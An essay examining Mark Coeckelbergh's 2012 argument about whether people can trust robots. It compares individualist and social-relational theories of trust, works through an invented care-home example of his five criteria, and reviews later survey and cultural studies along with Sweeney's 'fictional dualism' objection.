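# Mark Coeckelbergh on trust in robots and AI

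## Trust as a choice and trust as a social relation: the debate up to 2012

People say that they trust a friend, a bank or an airline, and sometimes a machine. Philosophers disagree about whether the word means the same thing in each case. Mark Coeckelbergh discussed the case of robots in "Can we trust robots?", published online in 2011 and in print in *Ethics and Information Technology* in 2012. He asks whether it makes sense to speak of trusting robots at all, and how anyone could evaluate such trust. He expressly postpones the separate question of when people may in fact trust a robot.

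Coeckelbergh is a Belgian philosopher of technology who worked at the University of Twente in the Netherlands when he wrote the paper. He later became a professor at the University of Vienna. In earlier articles, he had asked how robots appear to the people who deal with them.

Much of the paper concerns trust between people. Coeckelbergh argues that individuals usually find trust already present in their social relations rather than deciding to create it. He was arguing against much of the literature on e-trust, which is trust between people online or between people and software agents. Taddeo's *Trust in Technology* (2010) had just introduced a special journal issue on users' trust in technology, and several of the authors Coeckelbergh discusses wrote for that issue.

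### Relying on a tool and trusting a person

Someone who says she trusts her cleaning robot usually means she expects it to clean. She cannot be certain that it will, but she plans her day as if it will. Philosophers call this reliance. Charles Ess, who writes on the ethics of communication technology, gives the example of a ladder in *Trust and Information and Communication Technologies* (2020). He says a person relies on the ladder but does not trust it, because the ladder has no choice about whether to hold. Whether it holds depends on its design, its condition and the climber's weight.

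Trust between people has a moral side that mere reliance lacks. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Trust* follows the philosopher Annette Baier in distinguishing the two by how people react to failure. A broken alarm clock can disappoint its owner but cannot betray her. Trusting a person means accepting the risk of betrayal, counting on that person to be able and willing to do something, and leaving them some freedom. An employer who watches a worker's every move may rely on the worker, but past a certain point the watching replaces the trust. Trust also differs from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the one being trusted, and people often trust those who lack it.

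We can also trust an artefact indirectly, by trusting the people who make or use it. A passenger in an automated vehicle trusts the engineers to have done good work. People who never touch a military robot may still worry about what its users intend. In *It's not about technology*, the philosopher Joseph Pitt (2010) argued that all trust in technology is trust in people. He thought nobody can answer the question "Can we trust technology?", because there is no such thing as technology in general. Only specific questions have answers, and they are about whether to trust a particular person to do a particular thing. In a reply, Cook (2010) accepted Pitt's conclusion but disagreed with him about what trust is.

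Coeckelbergh accepts that people trust designers and users in this way. But he calls it one-sided to consider only this kind of trust, and equally one-sided to reduce trust in machines to reliance. To show what both views miss, he first needs to explain what trust between people is.

### Accounts that begin with individuals

Coeckelbergh sorts theories of trust into two families. He calls one "contractarian-individualist". In these accounts, individuals come first and then create trust between themselves, as parties to a contract create an agreement. He places most standard accounts in this family, beginning with those of two social scientists, which he draws from an overview by Taddeo.

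The sociologist Niklas Luhmann starts from the problem of coordination. A person who had to consider everything that other people might do would never act. Trust reduces this complexity by cutting the number of possibilities to consider, which makes more actions possible. Diego Gambetta defines trust as the subjective probability that one agent assigns to another's performing some action. Furlong, in *The Conceptualization of 'Trust' in Economic Thought*, finds the same idea throughout economics, where "trust" names a purely calculative theory of how agents assign probabilities to one another's behaviour.

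A small illustration shows how such a calculation works. The rule and the numbers are invented, and simpler than anything in Gambetta. Suppose that Anna is deciding whether to lend Ben some money. If he repays on the agreed terms she gains G, and if he does not she loses L. She puts the probability that he will repay at p. A calculating Anna trusts Ben if

pG > (1 − p)L, which is the same as p > L / (G + L).

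With a gain of 10 and a loss of 40, the threshold is p = 40/50 = 0.8, so she lends only if she thinks the chance of repayment is above 80 per cent. If the possible loss falls to 10, the threshold drops to 50 per cent.

The inequality does not include what Ben owes Anna, and she could do the same calculation for a second-hand car. Critics therefore object that Gambetta's view, and the others that the *Trust* entry calls "risk-assessment views", do not distinguish trust from mere reliance.

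Mariarosaria Taddeo's *Modelling trust in artificial agents* presents a much more detailed model, in which software agents delegate tasks to one another. Each agent divides a candidate's successes at similar tasks by its attempts and compares the result with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.9, a candidate with 95 successes in 100 attempts passes. The designer can fix the threshold, or the agents can derive it from the average performance of the group, but it must be high enough that delegating is better than doing the task alone. The record may come from dealings with third parties, so two agents that have never met can still trust each other. An agent with no relevant record is not trusted. Taddeo compares such agents to Robinson Crusoe and Friday, who at first deal with each other without trust and develop it only as they see results.

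Taddeo treats trust as a property of a relation, not as a second relation. When a buyer trusts a seller, the only relation is the purchase, and trust reduces the effort it takes because the buyer need not check or supervise the seller. If x is the share of its resources that an agent spends on supervising or replacing the other, the level of trust is y = (1 − 2x)³. Trust is therefore 1 when x = 0, zero when x = 0.5, and −1 when x = 1, a value she counts as full distrust. Other odd powers can replace the cube to allow for friendlier or more dangerous surroundings.

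The philosopher John Weckert is the last member of this group, though he fits it less well. He objects that rational accounts ignore the trust children have in their parents and friends have in each other. For him, trust is an attitude of seeing others as trustworthy. A person can choose to act *as if* she trusts, find that nothing bad happens, and come to actually trust. Coeckelbergh still counts this account as individualist because, he argues, it concerns one agent's attitude, and the agent still evaluates the other person, only later.

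### An account that begins with relations

Coeckelbergh calls his approach "phenomenological-social". Phenomenology is the branch of philosophy that describes how we experience things before we theorize about them. On this approach the community comes before the individual. People who ask whether to trust someone already stand in some relation to that person, as embodied beings whom others can hurt. That relation already involves a basic confidence that no formula captures and nobody fully controls. Taddeo's agent is uncertain whether it will reach its goal, whereas a person in Coeckelbergh's account who starts to doubt a friend is uncertain about their relationship, and so she is herself at stake.

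Coeckelbergh says his view is close to that of the Norwegian philosopher Bjørn Myskja, and in line with the phenomenological and virtue-ethical accounts that Ess had collected in *Trust and New Communication Technologies* (2010). Both draw on the Danish philosopher and theologian Knud Ejler Løgstrup, author of *The Ethical Demand* (1956). According to Ess, Løgstrup starts from the fact that human beings have bodies and so depend on one another to survive. Because of this dependence, they often cannot avoid the risk that trust involves. People form prejudices about strangers, but normally drop them when they meet in person.

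In *The categorical imperative and the ethics of trust*, Myskja contrasts Løgstrup's view of trust with contract theories of morality. For Løgstrup, people do not choose to trust or do so for a particular reason; they need a reason only to mistrust. Trust calls on me to take responsibility for the person who trusts me, whether or not she could do the same for me, whereas contract theories depend on reciprocity.

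Myskja's view, however, fits poorly with Coeckelbergh's. Coeckelbergh credits him with placing trust at the centre of the human condition, but Myskja attributes that view to Løgstrup and the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas. His own position, which comes from Immanuel Kant's later writings, is that mistrust is as natural as trust. On this account, people in society pretend to be better than they are, everyone knows it, and a prudent person keeps something back even from friends. Myskja concludes that trust online needs laws and security measures to protect it. Coeckelbergh's claim that trust comes first therefore owes more to Løgstrup, whom he does not cite, than to Myskja.

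### What trust has to do with responsibility

On the contractarian-individualist approach, being trusted brings responsibility. Coeckelbergh gives the example of someone who asks him to keep an eye on her bag. If he agrees and then walks away, he owes her an explanation. By asking and agreeing, they create what he calls a deontic field, a set of new duties. He takes this idea from John Searle, who explains institutions such as money and promises by what people jointly declare and accept.

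On this account, a duty arises only if both sides know about the trust. Suppose a man relies on his neighbour to switch on a radio every morning and uses the sound as an alarm, but the neighbour doesn't know this. If the radio stays silent one morning, the neighbour has done no wrong. The man's expectation was like his expectation that the sun will rise, and calling it trust would not have changed that.

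In the phenomenological-social approach, responsibility is already part of the relation, so nobody has to create the duty. Much of this responsibility is unspoken, and feelings such as friendship and love go with it. Coeckelbergh does not rework his two examples in these terms, but in the first, the approach would imply that the woman can ask a stranger to watch her bag because strangers in a waiting room already owe each other some consideration. Weckert's example of parents and children supports the approach more strongly. Parents are responsible for their baby even though it makes no request and receives no promise, which is hard to explain if duties come only from communicated expectations.

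Coeckelbergh's approach handles the baby case well but does not explain the radio case. The man and his neighbour have a social relation, yet it gives the neighbour no duty about the radio. So a relation alone does not determine which expectations matter morally. That must also depend on something else, such as custom, need or an understanding between the parties, and Coeckelbergh does not say what. The contractarian can explain the bag and the radio clearly, but explains the baby poorly.

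### Is trust simply the default?

Coeckelbergh considers an objection that would bring the two approaches together. A contractarian can hold that people trust unless there is good reason not to, rather than only when there is good reason to. Both sides could then agree that people trust without thinking about it and start assessing one another only when something goes wrong.

The philosophers Jeff Buechner and Herman Tavani developed a default model of this kind at about the same time, though Coeckelbergh does not cite them. *A Revision of the Buechner–Tavani Model of Digital Trust* (2020) sets out its five conditions. First, person A has a normative expectation that B will do something, meaning that A holds B to it rather than merely predicting it. Second, B is responsible for doing it. Third, A is disposed to expect that B will act responsibly. Fourth, A can be mistaken. Fifth, once these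 conditions hold, A develops a disposition to trust B and so does not have to establish trust afresh each time.

Buechner and Tavani take the idea of a zone of default trust from the philosopher Margaret Urban Walker. For example, passengers on a subway platform who do not know each other still expect one another to leave enough room for safety, and each knows that the others expect this too. In "diffuse" default trust, people have such expectations of an organisation. A traveller can resent an airline for dismal service without resenting any member of its staff. Buechner and Tavani extend both ideas to software agents, for instance in financial transactions over the Internet. In *Levels of trust in the context of machine ethics*, Tavani (2015) later distinguished four levels of trust between people and artificial agents, based on how autonomous the agents are, how much the people risk, and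 whether they deal with the agents directly.

Coeckelbergh replies that to call trust a "default" is still to treat it as a choice. In computing, a default is an option that someone has selected in advance and that the user can change, so the term implies that each person always has a choice about her relations with others, even if she seldom uses it. For a person who is aware of having that choice, he writes, "the seed of mistrust has already been planted". Experience also counts against this view, since people sometimes cannot help trusting someone despite good reasons not to, or mistrusting someone who has given them no cause. He accepts that people sometimes assess whether to trust, but denies that this describes human relations as a whole.

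The reply works against anyone who thinks individuals can turn trust on or off at will, but it is weaker against Buechner and Tavani. A passenger on the subway platform trusts because she has learned what is normal there, not because she has chosen to. Her trust comes from a shared practice, which is close to what Coeckelbergh himself describes. Later in the same paper he even uses the word "default", in quotation marks, for the trust that is already there when a human-robot relation grows as a social relation.

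A further difficulty is that "One trusts unless there is good reason not to" can be either a description of how people behave or a rule about when their trust is warranted. Coeckelbergh's examples count only against the description. A man who cannot help trusting a swindler has not chosen his trust, but under the rule it is still a mistake, because there was good reason not to trust the swindler. People also judge fears and beliefs as warranted or not without supposing that anyone chose them.

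More fundamentally, Coeckelbergh argues that all such judging presupposes a confidence that nobody has judged. This is plausible, but the confidence may not amount to trust. Stern (2017) raises this problem for Løgstrup in *'Trust is Basic'*. A small child on her first long car journey asks, "Are we nearly there yet?", and it does not occur to her that her father might lie. She does not distrust him, but perhaps she does not trust him either, since she has never considered whether to. Coeckelbergh could answer that the child depends on her father whether she knows it or not, and that this is enough for trust. He would then have to explain why the same is not true of a passenger and an aeroplane's autopilot, or accept that it is. He leans towards accepting it. Ess, who starts from the same ideas in Løgstrup, disagrees, arguing that people can rely on machines but not trust them, because machines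 lack human judgement, feeling and embodiment.

### Is the grouping fair?

Coeckelbergh classifies Gambetta correctly, but his classification fits Luhmann less well. In a passage that Stern quotes, Luhmann calls trust "a basic fact of social life" and says that without any trust a person could not get up in the morning. Nor could that person form distrust, because distrust in one direction requires trust in other directions. Luhmann adds that in many situations people can choose whether to trust, so his view differs from Løgstrup's. But his claim that particular choices rest on a trust nobody chose is very close to Coeckelbergh's own view.

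Taddeo could also object, since she says outright that her approach does not reduce all trust to rational choice. She studies software agents because their designers know exactly which criteria they use, and she then extends the model to people, including a gullible man who picks a bank at random because he would rather not think about his bills. Coeckelbergh acknowledges part of this, and he is right that the structure stays the same throughout. Even in her most general definition, someone with a goal chooses to reach it through someone else. Her closing pages support his label better than anything he quotes, because there she returns to Thomas Hobbes and describes a social contract, in which people end the war of all against all and found a society for the advantages of mutual trust.

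The classification starts to fail with Weckert. He writes of choosing to act as if one trusts, which sounds individualist. Yet Myskja finds that Weckert's idea of trust as a way of seeing others agrees well with Løgstrup and Levinas, the thinkers furthest from treating trust as a contract.

Coeckelbergh's division conflates two questions: whether trust starts with the individual or with the relation, and whether people choose to trust. Annette Baier, whom he does not cite either, shows that an individualist need not think all trust is chosen. She describes trust as one person's attitude towards another, a vulnerability that the person accepts because she does not expect ill will, which places her with the individualists on the first question. But in a passage that Stern also quotes, she holds that infants must be born with some confidence in whatever supports them, and that they keep it,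 without needing to choose to, until something shakes it.

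## What trusting a robot involves, according to the 2012 paper

Before discussing robots, Coeckelbergh says that when we ask whether one person trusts another, we already assume that both can use language, are free, and stand in some social relation. He calls these assumptions preconditions. Meeting them does not make trust justified, since a swindler and his victim meet them all.

### Language, freedom and social relations

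Coeckelbergh is referring to moral language, which people use to make promises and tell each other what they expect. On the contractarian-individualist approach, people create trust by using this language, so trust requires it. Yet he notes that theories of trust as calculation, which he groups with this approach, leave moral language out. In Gambetta's theory, for example, an agent can estimate a probability without speaking. On the phenomenological-social approach, trust also has non-linguistic preconditions, because a person who speaks of trust already has a body and lives among other people.

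Trust requires freedom on both sides. Nobody can force a person to trust, just as nobody can force a true gift. The person who receives the trust must also be able to misuse it, because there would be no point in trusting if the outcome were certain. Coeckelbergh connects this with Taddeo's view that trusting involves handing over a task without supervising it. He adds that people have less control over giving and receiving trust than the individualist supposes.

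The two approaches differ most over social relations. Individualists think people produce these relations, while Coeckelbergh thinks people start from them. He considers the objection that a person can trust herself, apparently without any social relation. He answers that self-trust is at best a special case, and that it may depend on her talking with herself as if she were two people. This answer is not very convincing, since someone can trust herself to wake at six without any inner conversation, but little in his argument about robots depends on it.

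Robots seem not to meet two preconditions for trust, language and freedom. A machine that plays the sentence "I promise" has not promised anything, and a machine that only follows its program cannot betray anyone. Coeckelbergh accepts that robots lack both, but he thinks they are more than tools, and he describes two ways of explaining how people could trust them.

### Robots as agents

One way is to describe both humans and robots as agents. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) give three guidelines for what counts as an agent. An agent is interactive (it responds to a stimulus by changing its state), autonomous (it can change its state without a stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes). Whether something meets these guidelines depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features that an observer chooses to consider.

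None of this requires a mind. Floridi and Sanders argue that something can even be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. In their account, an observer sets a threshold for the features being considered, and the agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it.

Taddeo bases her model of trust on agents of this kind, which earn trust through their record of success. The trust covers only a particular sort of task. A buyer who trusts an eBay seller to deliver the goods does not also trust him to be a good lawyer or astronaut. Coeckelbergh notes that Taddeo's model lets an individualist use the same concepts for people and robots. But it does so by leaving out promises and human freedom, so the critics' objection to Gambetta applies to it too.

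### Robots as they appear

Coeckelbergh prefers to ask how a robot appears to the people who deal with it. He draws on Don Ihde, an American philosopher who classified the ways people relate to technology. In one, a person looks through her glasses and stops noticing them. In another, an operator at a nuclear power plant reads a control panel to learn about places too dangerous to enter. In a third, a person relates to the technology as if it were someone, and Ihde calls it a quasi-other. The same object can have several such meanings, so one person may treat a robot as a machine and another as an animal or a person.

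For Coeckelbergh this is a matter of degree. Some drivers talk to their navigation devices, and robots that resemble humans produce the experience more strongly. A robot that appears to speak, to be free and to be a social other can gain what he calls "virtual trust" or "quasi-trust", but it must play the "social game" well, which includes pretending. He takes the idea of pretending from Myskja's discussion of Kant, who thought people become better by pretending to be better than they are. Coeckelbergh admits that a robot must also pretend to be a kind of thing it is not, but he still holds that such appearances support trust, which later critics dispute.

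He expected readers to object that such robots were science fiction, and replied that people respond socially to machines that are far from perfect copies of humans. Users' responses to chatbots have since supported his reply. One user in *Digital Companionship* (2025) described ChatGPT as "something in-between" a tool and a human, and another admitted to automatically treating it as a person while knowing it was an AI. But a machine can appear to speak very well without appearing to be free. One user in the same study could reset the emotional course of her relationship with a chatbot whenever she liked. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) likewise describes conversational AI in intimate relationships as a quasi-other that largely reflects the user back to herself.

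Coeckelbergh adds that the person may even feel the trust to be "mutual" (his quotation marks). *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) argues that trust is reciprocal by definition, so roboticists who study one-way trust in a robot are working with an impoverished idea of it. Merely feeling that trust is mutual would not meet this definition, and Coeckelbergh does not claim that it would. He leaves the question of whether robots have reasons to trust us for another occasion.

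### The five criteria in a care home

He then supposes, for the sake of argument, that nobody can build a robot that appears to meet the human preconditions. He thinks people could still evaluate their trust in robots by functional, agency-based, social-relational and existential criteria. With the appearance-based criterion, that makes five. The paper explains them only briefly, so an invented case may help. A care home gives a resident named Ruth a robot that comes to her chair at eight every morning and reminds her to take her medicine.

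The functional criterion is whether the robot does what people expect of it as a means to an end they have set. Ruth's robot meets it by arriving on time with the right reminder. A review of research, *Building trust in the age of human-machine interaction*, bases trust in robots almost entirely on such performance and treats social ties as a basis only for trust between people. But whether a robot performs well depends on whose end is used to judge it. If the medicine makes Ruth drowsy and she would rather stay awake, a punctual robot serves the home's purpose and not hers.

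On the agency-based criterion, the robot must first count as an agent. It responds when Ruth speaks, starts its round by itself, and learns to come later on Sundays. The level of abstraction matters here, because Ruth sees the robot start without any stimulus, while an engineer sees a signal from its clock. The staff then compare its record with a threshold and decide how closely to watch it. If they spend a quarter of the task's resources on checking the robot, Taddeo's formula gives a trust level of (1 − 2 × 0.25)³ = 0.125, which is very low, even if the robot has never missed a morning.

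The appearance-based criterion concerns how the robot seems to Ruth. If it greets her by name, says it will come back in ten minutes and seems to decide when to insist, she may trust it much as she would trust an attentive nurse, but a beeping box on wheels would not meet the criterion.

The same box could meet the social-relational criterion. This criterion depends on a bond that the person feels and lives with, whatever she thinks the machine is. Coeckelbergh stresses that the robot need not appear to her as a quasi-other. Over several months the box may become part of Ruth's mornings, until she no longer wonders whether it will come. Coeckelbergh says that if the relation has become social, trust is already there.

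Survey evidence suggests that trust in AI involves more than performance. Tampere University's *New study examines trust in artificial intelligence and its developers* reports on a 2024 survey of 11,259 people in twelve countries. Across the countries, people who felt connected when they used AI tended to trust it more, while the role of users' sense of competence varied. The survey cannot show whether the connection produces the trust or the reverse.

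Coeckelbergh also leaves unclear what makes Ruth's relation with the box *social*. Her kettle is part of her mornings too, and she doesn't wonder whether it will boil. If familiarity is enough, she has a trust relation with every appliance she is used to. If it isn't, something else must distinguish the robot from the kettle. The obvious candidate is how the robot appears, but this criterion was supposed to avoid relying on that.

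The existential criterion concerns how the robot affects Ruth's understanding of herself and the person she becomes. Coeckelbergh takes it partly from Kiran and Verbeek's *Trusting our selves to technology* (2010). They object to the common picture of people and technologies as separate things that affect each other only from outside. On that picture, trust lies somewhere between reliance and suspicion. Kiran and Verbeek think technologies help make people who they are, so anyone who uses a technology trusts herself to it. This trust is a form of confidence, but it can be critical, because people can take an active part in how technology shapes them.

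Using the robot may make Ruth someone who manages without a visiting nurse, or someone who no longer tries to remember things herself. She takes an active part in this if she chooses when the robot reminds her and can send it away. Coeckelbergh thinks Kiran and Verbeek neglect the social side of trust and treat trust as too deliberate. Ruth, for example, may have trusted herself to the robot long before she thought about it.

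### When the criteria disagree

Suppose the home requires a robot to give at least 98 correct reminders out of 100. One robot gives 99, but Ruth resents it because it replaced a nurse she liked. Another gives only 88, but she has named it and looks forward to its visits.

| Criterion | Reliable but resented | Loved but faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Passes, if the home's purpose is the one that counts | Fails |
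| Agency-based | Passes, if the staff stop checking | Fails |
| Appearance-based | Uncertain: Ruth may see a machine or a bossy person | Passes, if she loves it as a quasi-other |
| Social-relational | Uncertain: she has a bond with it, but a hostile one | Passes |
| Existential | Doubtful: she feels managed | Mixed: she has company but may lose her health |

Coeckelbergh does not rank the criteria or explain how to combine them. If a missed dose is dangerous, the functional criterion should surely outweigh Ruth's affection for the robot. The functional criterion would matter less if the robot only kept her company. Different criteria also suit different people. The nurse who hands over the task needs to know the robot's record, while Ruth has to live with the robot.

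The five criteria also do not all measure the same thing. Ruth's affection for the faulty robot shows that she trusts it, even though its record shows that she shouldn't. Coeckelbergh offers all five as ways to "evaluate" trust, but the social-relational criterion mainly establishes whether trust exists. The resented robot raises a problem even for that use. Resentment is a social response that people seldom feel towards an alarm clock, so Ruth's relation with this robot is arguably social, but she has little trust in it. Coeckelbergh accepts elsewhere in the paper that people sometimes cannot help mistrusting, so a social relation cannot guarantee trust.

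### Six hypotheses about culture

Coeckelbergh thinks that culture affects how people apply all of these criteria, and he offers six hypotheses that could guide research. The easiest to test concerns social relations. He expects people to trust robots more where robots are already part of society, and researchers could measure people's contact with robots separately from their trust. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, cite a review of fifty studies as evidence that suggests the opposite. According to the review, people in Japan and Korea seem to meet robots more often than people in Western countries but see them less positively, possibly because their expectations are more realistic. However, contact with robots is only a rough measure of what Coeckelbergh means by robots being part of society.

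Researchers could also test his hypothesis that a robot must imitate the moral language of the particular culture. Cirasa and Conti (2025), in *Mapping trust and cultural dimensions in Human-Robot Interaction*, describe a relevant experiment in Lebanon. When two robots offered little knowledge, people found the one that spoke Standard Arabic more credible, but when both offered more, people tended to favour the one that spoke the local dialect. However, the experiment measured credibility, not how people respond to a robot's promises.

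On freedom, Coeckelbergh hypothesizes that it is harder for a robot to appear free where people value individual freedom more. An experimenter could test this by showing the same robot to people who differ in how much they value freedom. On function, he hypothesizes that cultures differ in their goals and in the means they accept, so robots in elderly care may trouble people less in some places than in others. Researchers can use surveys to look for such differences, but the hypothesis is so broad that almost any difference would fit it.

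The remaining two claims are harder to test. One is that the term "agent" may make less sense in less individualistic societies, which is mostly a claim about theories. The other is that people will trust robots more where their culture separates subjects from objects less sharply. This predicts a level of trust, but testing it would first require a way to measure the separation.

Zhang, Jing and Gu (2026), in *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?*, asked 289 adults in China and 288 in the United States, all from online panels, to rate their trust in AI and in various groups of people on a scale from 1 to 5. Trust in embodied AI, which ranged from robotic vacuum cleaners to military robots, averaged 4.05 in China and 3.46 in the United States.

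These averages cannot show that Coeckelbergh's explanation is correct, because the study did not measure how far robots are part of either society or how people separate subjects from objects. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the Chinese participants judged embodied AI somewhat as they judge people, while the Americans judged it as a tool. This would fit Coeckelbergh's explanation, but part of the evidence is weak. People's general readiness to trust helped account for their trust in embodied AI in China but not in the United States. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the questionnaire for that readiness had a reliability of 0.72 in China and only 0.26 in the United States, so the American result may simply reflect a poor measure.

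Karpus and colleagues found a different pattern when they compared players in Japan with earlier players in the United States in a game for small sums of money. The first player can end the game with 30 points each, or trust the second player, who then either gives both of them 70 points or takes 100 and leaves the first with nothing. As first players, 79 per cent of people in Japan and 78 per cent in the United States trusted an AI partner. When the AI had trusted them, 56 per cent of second players in Japan chose the equal split, compared with 34 per cent in the United States. So in this game the countries differed on the question Coeckelbergh had put off, whether a machine would have reason to trust us.

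Both studies compare countries, which are not the same as cultures. Karpus and colleagues acknowledge this and mention language, economics and politics as other possible causes of the differences. Cirasa and Conti found only seven studies from the past decade that met their criteria for research on trust, culture and robots. All seven also equated culture with nationality, and none had people interact with a physical robot.

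*Beyond the machine* reports that in both Japan and the United Kingdom, people who trusted the government, university scientists and other people in general were more likely to trust AI. This supports Coeckelbergh's view that trust in machines grows out of a wider social setting, but it fits equally well with Pitt's view that trust in technology is really trust in people.

The claim that trust comes first, already present in people's relations, also may not hold in every culture. Wright (2022), in a summary of Coeckelbergh's paper with the same title, *Can we trust robots?*, cites research by Meinert according to which people in Uganda normally begin a relationship from distrust. Coeckelbergh leaves some room for this, since he says that his own way of thinking about trust depends on his culture.

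### Expectations and appearances

In his conclusion, Coeckelbergh concedes that people can assess their relations with robots rationally, just as they can with one another. Testing Ruth's robot before giving it to her would therefore be consistent with his account.

He also concedes that people may trust some robots too much, especially if they extend to machines the basic confidence they have in one another. This concession gives the functional criterion more weight than the rest of the paper suggests, because "too much" has to mean more than the robot's abilities justify, and people can't judge those abilities from their bond with the robot.

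He advises adjusting what people expect of robots, perhaps by changing how robots look and behave. He quotes Rosalind Picard, the founder of affective computing, which deals with computers and emotion. She warned that people may expect human-like understanding from a machine with a personality, and that the machine may need to explain what it can and cannot do. If Ruth's robot looks like a nurse, she may expect it to notice when she is ill. The home could choose a plainer design, or have the robot tell her that it keeps time but cannot judge her health. She might then feel less virtual trust, but she could keep the trust that comes from their mornings together, since that never depended on the robot's looks.

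## Is it enough that a machine appears trustworthy? Evidence and objections, 2012 to 2026

From 2014, the European research project DREAM developed robots for therapy with autistic children, and Coeckelbergh worked on its ethics. It gave him a practical case for his ideas about trust. When a robot acts more on its own, parents and therapists have less control over what happens to the child. On his web page about the *DREAM project*, he asks whether parents would be happy to leave their child "in the hands of the robot", and whether the child would trust it.

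### Two surveys on robots in autism therapy

Coeckelbergh and six colleagues published a survey on these questions in 2016. Richardson and Coeckelbergh report in *Ethics white book for child-robot interaction for children with ASD* (2017) that 416 people took part and the researchers excluded 22 for incomplete answers. They recruited mainly through autism organisations and earlier research contacts in Romania, Belgium, the Netherlands and England. A one-minute video explained what a social robot is. On trust, they asked whether people would trust a robot, mobile or not, and whether it should respond to a child's behaviour without an operator. They also asked whether children would be safe with a robot with and without a therapist supervising.

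Most participants (85 per cent) thought it ethically acceptable to use robots in therapy for autistic children, and 84 per cent agreed that a robot could support the interaction between therapist and child. But 44 per cent opposed replacing therapists with robots. Participants were also wary of the bonds that matter most in Coeckelbergh's theory. Only 43 per cent found it acceptable for a child to see the robot as a friend, and only 40 per cent found it acceptable for a child to become attached to it. More participants accepted robots that look like animals (74 per cent) than robots that look like humans (55 per cent).

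These figures measure what people find acceptable, and Richardson and Coeckelbergh give no figures for the trust questions. Acceptance is poor evidence of trust here, since a parent may accept a robot because a therapist is watching it. Parents of autistic children made up 23 per cent of the participants and therapists or teachers 17 per cent, so many participants had no direct part in such therapy. In a second analysis of the survey, parents accepted robots in therapy slightly less than people with no connection to autism did.

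Coeckelbergh and his colleagues recommended "supervised autonomy", in which the robot does some things by itself while the therapist stays in the room and intervenes if necessary. They expected this to increase trust among parents and therapists. That would be odd on Taddeo's model, because supervision lowers trust. The recommendation makes better sense if parents trust the therapist, or the therapist and the robot together, rather than the robot alone. *Trusting the (un)trustworthy?* (2025) develops this idea for care robots, arguing that people cannot have an intimate relation of trust with a robot but can trust a team of humans and robots.

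*A Systematic Review of Research on Robot-Assisted Therapy for Children with Autism*, which covers 38 articles from 2010 to 2019, also recommends supervised use to create trust. The advice is sensible, but an opinion survey like the one from 2016 cannot show that supervision has this effect.

In *Stakeholder acceptance of a robot-assisted social training scenario for autistic children*, Frenkel, Kirst and colleagues (2025) surveyed 40 autistic adults, 40 professionals and 43 caregivers about a more specific use. Everyone watched two three-minute videos of a training programme in which children aged 7 to 12 practise recognising emotions and calming themselves when frustrated. In one video, the humanoid robot Pepper led the training while a therapist kept overall control. In the other, shown for comparison, a tablet displaying a similar-looking character took Pepper's place.

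On a scale from 0 to 100, acceptance averaged 61.6 for the robot and 71.2 for the tablet. When participants compared the two directly, 35 per cent preferred the tablet, about 25 per cent preferred the robot, 33 per cent supported both and about 7 per cent rejected both. They expected the two to be about equally enjoyable. Nearly a third worried about the effort of using the robot in therapy, about twice as many as raised ethical concerns. By far the best predictor of whether people would use the robot was how useful they thought it would be.

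Having a body did not make people more willing to accept the robot. They cared mostly about usefulness, which is part of Coeckelbergh's functional criterion. However, the participants never met Pepper, so they could not form the kind of bond he describes. Frenkel and colleagues also measured acceptance rather than trust.

A small study of another humanoid robot, QTrobot, did measure trust. In *How trustworthy are robots in supporting children with neurodevelopmental disorders*, whose abstract appears on the manufacturer's website, 31 students of psychomotor therapy rated robot behaviour that the researchers had staged to look either trustworthy or untrustworthy. Trustworthy-looking behaviour raised the ratings significantly, especially for capability, reliability and sincerity. This supports Coeckelbergh's claim that people trust robots that appear trustworthy. But a company with something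 to hide could also stage a robot's behaviour to make it look sincere.

### Trust in a façade

The main objection to Coeckelbergh is that people may well trust what appears trustworthy, but that does not show that they should. *Should we Trust Social Robots* (2025) calls this trust without trustworthiness. People perceive social robots as trustworthy and treat them that way, although robots seem to lack the properties that would make them either trustworthy or untrustworthy. The paper concludes that people should not trust social robots for now, because the robots could do harm and it may be unclear who is responsible for repairing it. Coeckelbergh could accept this without changing his 2012 argument, since he had put off the question of when people may trust a robot.

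Paula Sweeney (2026), in *Trusting Conversational Artificial Intelligence in Mental Healthcare Provision*, applies to chatbots an argument that she first made about social robots in 2022. It is harder for Coeckelbergh to set aside, because she accepts his account of how trust in robots arises. Her worry is that the façade which makes this trust possible can also undermine it. In 2022 she set out the problem roughly as follows:

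1. People come to trust social robots through social interaction with them.
2. This works because designers make the robots imitate the behaviour by which people win one another's trust.
3. In people, that behaviour is usually good evidence of a cooperative attitude.
4. In robots, it is not evidence of any attitude.
5. People who trust a robot assume that its behaviour is sufficient evidence of a cooperative attitude.

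It would follow that nobody is warranted in trusting a social robot. Sweeney avoids this conclusion by rejecting the fifth step. She contrasts robot owners with Wiley, a five-year-old in a thought experiment by the philosopher Jonathan Tallant. Wiley's sister tricks him into believing that his blackboard is communicating with him. He trusts it and will feel betrayed when he learns the truth, but he should not have trusted it, because it is only a blackboard. According to Sweeney, owners of social robots, unlike Wiley, know they are dealing with a machine and go along with the pretence.

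Sweeney calls her view "fictional dualism". A social robot is a manufactured product, and its owner also imagines a character for it in response to how it behaves. For example, the owner of PARO, a robotic baby seal that comforts elderly people, might name it Snowy and grow fond of her, and still be able to remind herself that Snowy is a fiction. She can reasonably trust Snowy as long as the product is reliable, which for Sweeney means that it does what the manufacturer advertises and does nothing else secretly. If PARO recorded private conversations and the manufacturer sold them to a marketing company, Snowy would be just as affectionate as before, so nothing in the owner's relationship with her would reveal the problem.

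People can hide their intentions too, but Sweeney points out that their behaviour generally matches their intentions, and that trust between people would be impossible if it didn't. A robot's friendly behaviour never expresses an intention of its own, so its owner needs some other reason for confidence.

Two other findings suggest that her example is realistic. *The Social Triad Model* describes a study in which eleven participants imagined the care robots they would like to have. The participants concluded that it would be easier to trust a robot than a person to keep a secret, partly because the robot would not judge them. Yet the secret's safety depends on who runs the robot and where the data go. In the 2016 survey, about 78 per cent of participants found it acceptable for a robot to record and store information about an autistic child, and 6 per cent objected. Richardson and Coeckelbergh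 suggest that people may not associate robots with privacy problems as they do computers.

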